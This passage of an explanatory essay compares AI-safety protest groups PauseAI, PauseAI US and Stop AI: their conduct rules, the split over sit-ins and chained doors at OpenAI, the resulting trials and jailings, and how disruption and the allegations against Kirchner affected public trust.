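The most useful example for a lab picket comes from Google. In 2018, about 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to recognise people and objects in drone footage, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. This supports Elmore's decision to protest as people left work. But the Google employees persuaded the company while they still worked there. If the people most troubled by OpenAI's work had quit, as the sign advised, fewer would have been left to sign a letter.

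## Rules of conduct and the break with activists who wanted to disrupt

The first DeepMind picketers promised to stay on the pavement, avoid arrest and talk respectfully with staff. There are no known reports of arrests at PauseAI's protests outside the labs in 2023 and 2024. But by the end of 2024, two activists who had been involved with PauseAI were blocking OpenAI's doors with a group of their own.

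### The code of conduct

PauseAI asks protesters to make eight pledges, of which the first and sixth are the most important. In the first, protesters promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression and not to provoke it in others. In the sixth, they promise to obey local, regional and national law, and to follow police instructions unless these conflict with their own rights or safety. They also promise to respect police and bystanders, welcome people of all backgrounds, report hazards and breaches of the code, protect the movement's reputation, and talk about solutions rather than doom.

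None of the pledges mentions doors or pavements, but none has to, because chaining a company's door or refusing to leave its land is usually illegal. PauseAI had a code of conduct by the time of the first DeepMind picket, though the wording may have changed since.

PauseAI's reasons are mostly about reputation. Its guide tells organisers not to direct their anger at people near the protest, because "we need to be the good guys here" and some people already think the campaigners are crazy. It discourages swearing on signs because the media often won't publish it. The guide also recommends starting a protest with "ridiculous dances or chants", which seems to risk making the campaigners look crazy.

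PauseAI also claims in the guide that there is no evidence of protests backfiring unless they are violent. If this is true, it is a good reason to avoid violence, but it is not a reason to obey the law, since people can break the law peacefully, for example by sitting in a doorway. The activists who left PauseAI objected to the rule against breaking the law and said they were also against violence.

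### Vetted signs and a clear pavement

PauseAI US says it has a stricter routine. In a public statement in November 2025, it said it consults the authorities and any on-site security staff when planning protests, and that its volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and follow the law. Organisers check signs and reject any with words or images that could suggest violence, such as blood, even if the maker didn't intend it. They also reject exaggerated or figurative language that could sound like a threat. One volunteer makes sure protesters don't block the pavement.

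PauseAI US published this account just after OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from Sam Kirchner, with whom PauseAI US had once organised a protest. The statement was therefore partly a defence, and it described the group's practice in late 2025. Before the February 2024 protest, Elmore had expected people to put whatever they wanted on their signs, which doesn't sound like vetting. She may have meant any message within reason, or she may have introduced the checks later. PauseAI US said of that protest only that it had met the group's standards on nonviolence and the law.

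The ban on figurative language is stricter than it sounds, because people who fear extinction readily use violent images. The rules might have prohibited a London protester's sign from May 2024 that compared the human race to Russian roulette.

### The argument over sit-ins

Kirchner ran social media accounts and organised protests under the name No AGI. Kirchner and PauseAI US held a joint protest in February 2024. PauseAI US did most of the organising, and the protest followed PauseAI US's rules.

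By that May, some of PauseAI's supporters wanted to go further. According to WIRED's report on the London protest, members of the group's Discord discussed holding sit-ins at AI companies' headquarters and chaining themselves to the doors. Elmore firmly opposed illegal action of this kind.

Guido Reichstadter favoured civil resistance. He met Kirchner through PauseAI and came to San Francisco in 2024, according to Morgan (2026), who writes that the two men bonded over the idea. In 2022, Reichstadter had spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. He and Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024. The podcast Consistently Candid's *Should we be engaging in civil disobedience to protest AGI development?* names Remmelt Ellen as another founder, though Morgan calls him an adviser.

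"I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. PauseAI US said in its statement that its leaders had not let the two men do things like chain themselves to OpenAI's doors, and that the men founded Stop AI for this reason. Reichstadter's account, as Morgan reports it, also centres on PauseAI's ban on direct action but includes no expulsion. Nobody has given a date for the split, which probably came between the February protest and October, when Stop AI announced a blockade. Kirchner already had his own group, so it is unclear exactly what Elmore expelled him from.

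Kirchner defended the new group in a 2024 press release, which WIRED later quoted. He said people in technology might see PauseAI as radical, but the general public did not, and the public would not find stopping AGI altogether radical either. In his view, then, PauseAI was too concerned with how people in technology saw it.

### What Stop AI wanted

The groups also disagreed about the goal. Stop AI wants governments to ban AGI permanently and destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4. Unlike PauseAI, it believes that guaranteeing AGI's safety is impossible, and it wants a federal agency whose members all share that belief.

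Stop AI wants to limit training runs to 10^25 operations at first, the same figure as PauseAI's, and later to 10^12, which is ten trillion times lower. It believes the lower limit would still allow some specialised tools, but it would allow almost none. An ordinary laptop can do 10^12 operations in seconds, and training software to recognise cancer in scans takes far more. Stop AI compares the limit to the speed of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, so it seems to have confused the total number of operations in a training run with the number a computer performs each second.

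Stop AI hopes to win the ban by bringing 3.5% of the population, about 12 million people in the United States, into peaceful protest. The figure comes from research on movements that tried to overthrow governments, which found a very high success rate among those that reached this level. Stop AI admits that the research was about a different kind of goal and says it uses the figure only to show the power of peaceful protest.

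Stop AI's other model is Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and company entrances. Stop AI credits the group with ending new oil and gas licences in Britain, with far less than 1% of the population taking part. As with PauseAI and the British summit, the order of events doesn't show that the protests caused the outcome.

In its press release for the October blockade, Stop AI claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. An organiser who annotated the release in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* thought a small group could be a nuisance to OpenAI and attract attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities working together to restrict its data, labour, uses and hardware.

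The protesters planned to sit down at the gate of OpenAI's Florida Street building at noon on 21 October 2024. They expected the police to arrest them, and they intended to return after each release until a court held them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that a person broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. The organiser noted that climate activists had tried this defence with mixed results. He thought that if it worked, Stop AI might be free to keep blocking entrances.

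### A few feet from the pavement

Stop AI blocked OpenAI's doors more than once between October 2024 and February 2025. On 22 February 2025, its members chained and locked the front doors of the headquarters on Third Street and sat down in front of them. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), police told them they were on private property but could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, the officers cited them and cut the chains.

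KQED reported that the offices were closed that Saturday, so the blockade can't have stopped much work. If the protesters had accepted the offer, they could have made the same speeches in nearly the same place, but there would have been no trial, and the defendants wanted one. They admitted blocking the business and told KQED that they were going to court to raise awareness.

The legal consequences were heavy for such a small group. A jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, of four offences, including trespassing and unlawful assembly. She received a 14-day sentence, according to Human Rights Research's *AI Safety Protester Jailed*. Reichstadter was jailed in December 2025 for allegedly breaking a court order that barred him from OpenAI's premises, and KQED found that he was being held without bond. The order also shows a practical advantage of lawful pickets, since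 the same people can come back the following week.

Arrests also limit who can join, because people who already worry about losing a job for carrying a placard are unlikely to risk a criminal record. About 20 Stop AI members were with Kaufmyn when her trial was due to begin, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. PauseAI's London march of February 2026 was far larger, though a march is easier to attend than a court hearing.

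### The case for disruption

Stop AI got a lot of publicity for its size. KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) attributes its growing notoriety to direct action, including when someone served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage. Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had drawn worldwide attention and led to the subpoena. He was right about the subpoena, since without charges there would have been no trial for Altman to testify at. Kaufmyn's jail term made news again in 2026. She is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI, according to a report that appears in Note's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message for OpenAI*. That must mean the first to serve a sentence, because Reichstadter had been in jail months earlier.

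Reporters therefore drew on one Saturday's protest for more than a year, but activists can get attention without blocking a door. Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025 drew coverage from Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge, according to Morgan. The strike's connection to Stop AI is uncertain. KALW counts it among the group's actions, but Morgan reports that Reichstadter had left in August after internal disputes, and Stop AI says it removed him that year.

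The argument from sincerity is harder for PauseAI to answer. Elmore argued that a placard shows somebody is serious, and by that reasoning going to jail shows it better. Kaufmyn said she believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what anyone else would do if they believed it too. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, an online discussion from 2026, argued that people who warn of mass death and then propose something mild convince listeners they don't mean it.

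The weakness of disruption is that onlookers can accept that the protesters are sincere and still think they're wrong. Civil disobedience works best when much of the public already shares the complaint and needs a push to act. Stop AI cited a poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, but its own organiser expected that most did not yet feel strongly about it. PauseAI's caution makes more sense for that audience, at least until people know what the argument is about.

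### Public trust

Stop AI's manner probably harmed it more than its sit-ins did. A reader told the organiser that the October press release would hurt the cause because it put the chance of AGI causing extinction above 99%, a claim that even most people worried about AI did not believe. The organiser broadly agreed. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at an Effective Altruism Global conference in February 2025 and called a speaker a murderer. PauseAI's pledge of respect would have prohibited this.

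The allegations against Kirchner were far more damaging. In November 2025 Stop AI said that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. It expelled him, told the police and warned the AI companies, though it knew of no specific threat. WIRED reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. Kirchner disappeared, so the public account comes mostly from other people.

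The evidence that peaceful lawbreaking leads to violence is thin, since it concerns one man, whose own group reported him. PauseAI's rules did not keep it free of suspicion. The man accused of trying to firebomb Altman's home in April 2026 had joined both groups' online forums, and Goldman reports that he posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, blamed apocalyptic talk, which she said could radicalise anxious young people without any call to violence. If she is right, vetting signs for blood won't help much while the message is still that everyone may die. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought nonviolent organising mattered all the more because it gave people an alternative to violence.

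Some people think a more extreme group helps moderates by making them look reasonable, which scholars call the radical flank effect. PauseAI could benefit from Stop AI in this way only if the public can tell the two groups apart. They have similar names and have picketed the same company, and PauseAI US felt it had to announce that Stop AI was completely separate.

In 2026 PauseAI also broke with PauseAI US, whose leader, Elmore, had expelled two activists for wanting to break the law. It withdrew its endorsement in a dispute over how Elmore talked about people. PauseAI's stated principles ruled out attacking people's character, which it considered incompatible with nonviolence. Several commenters found this absurd, because campaigners need to be able to say whether they trust an executive.
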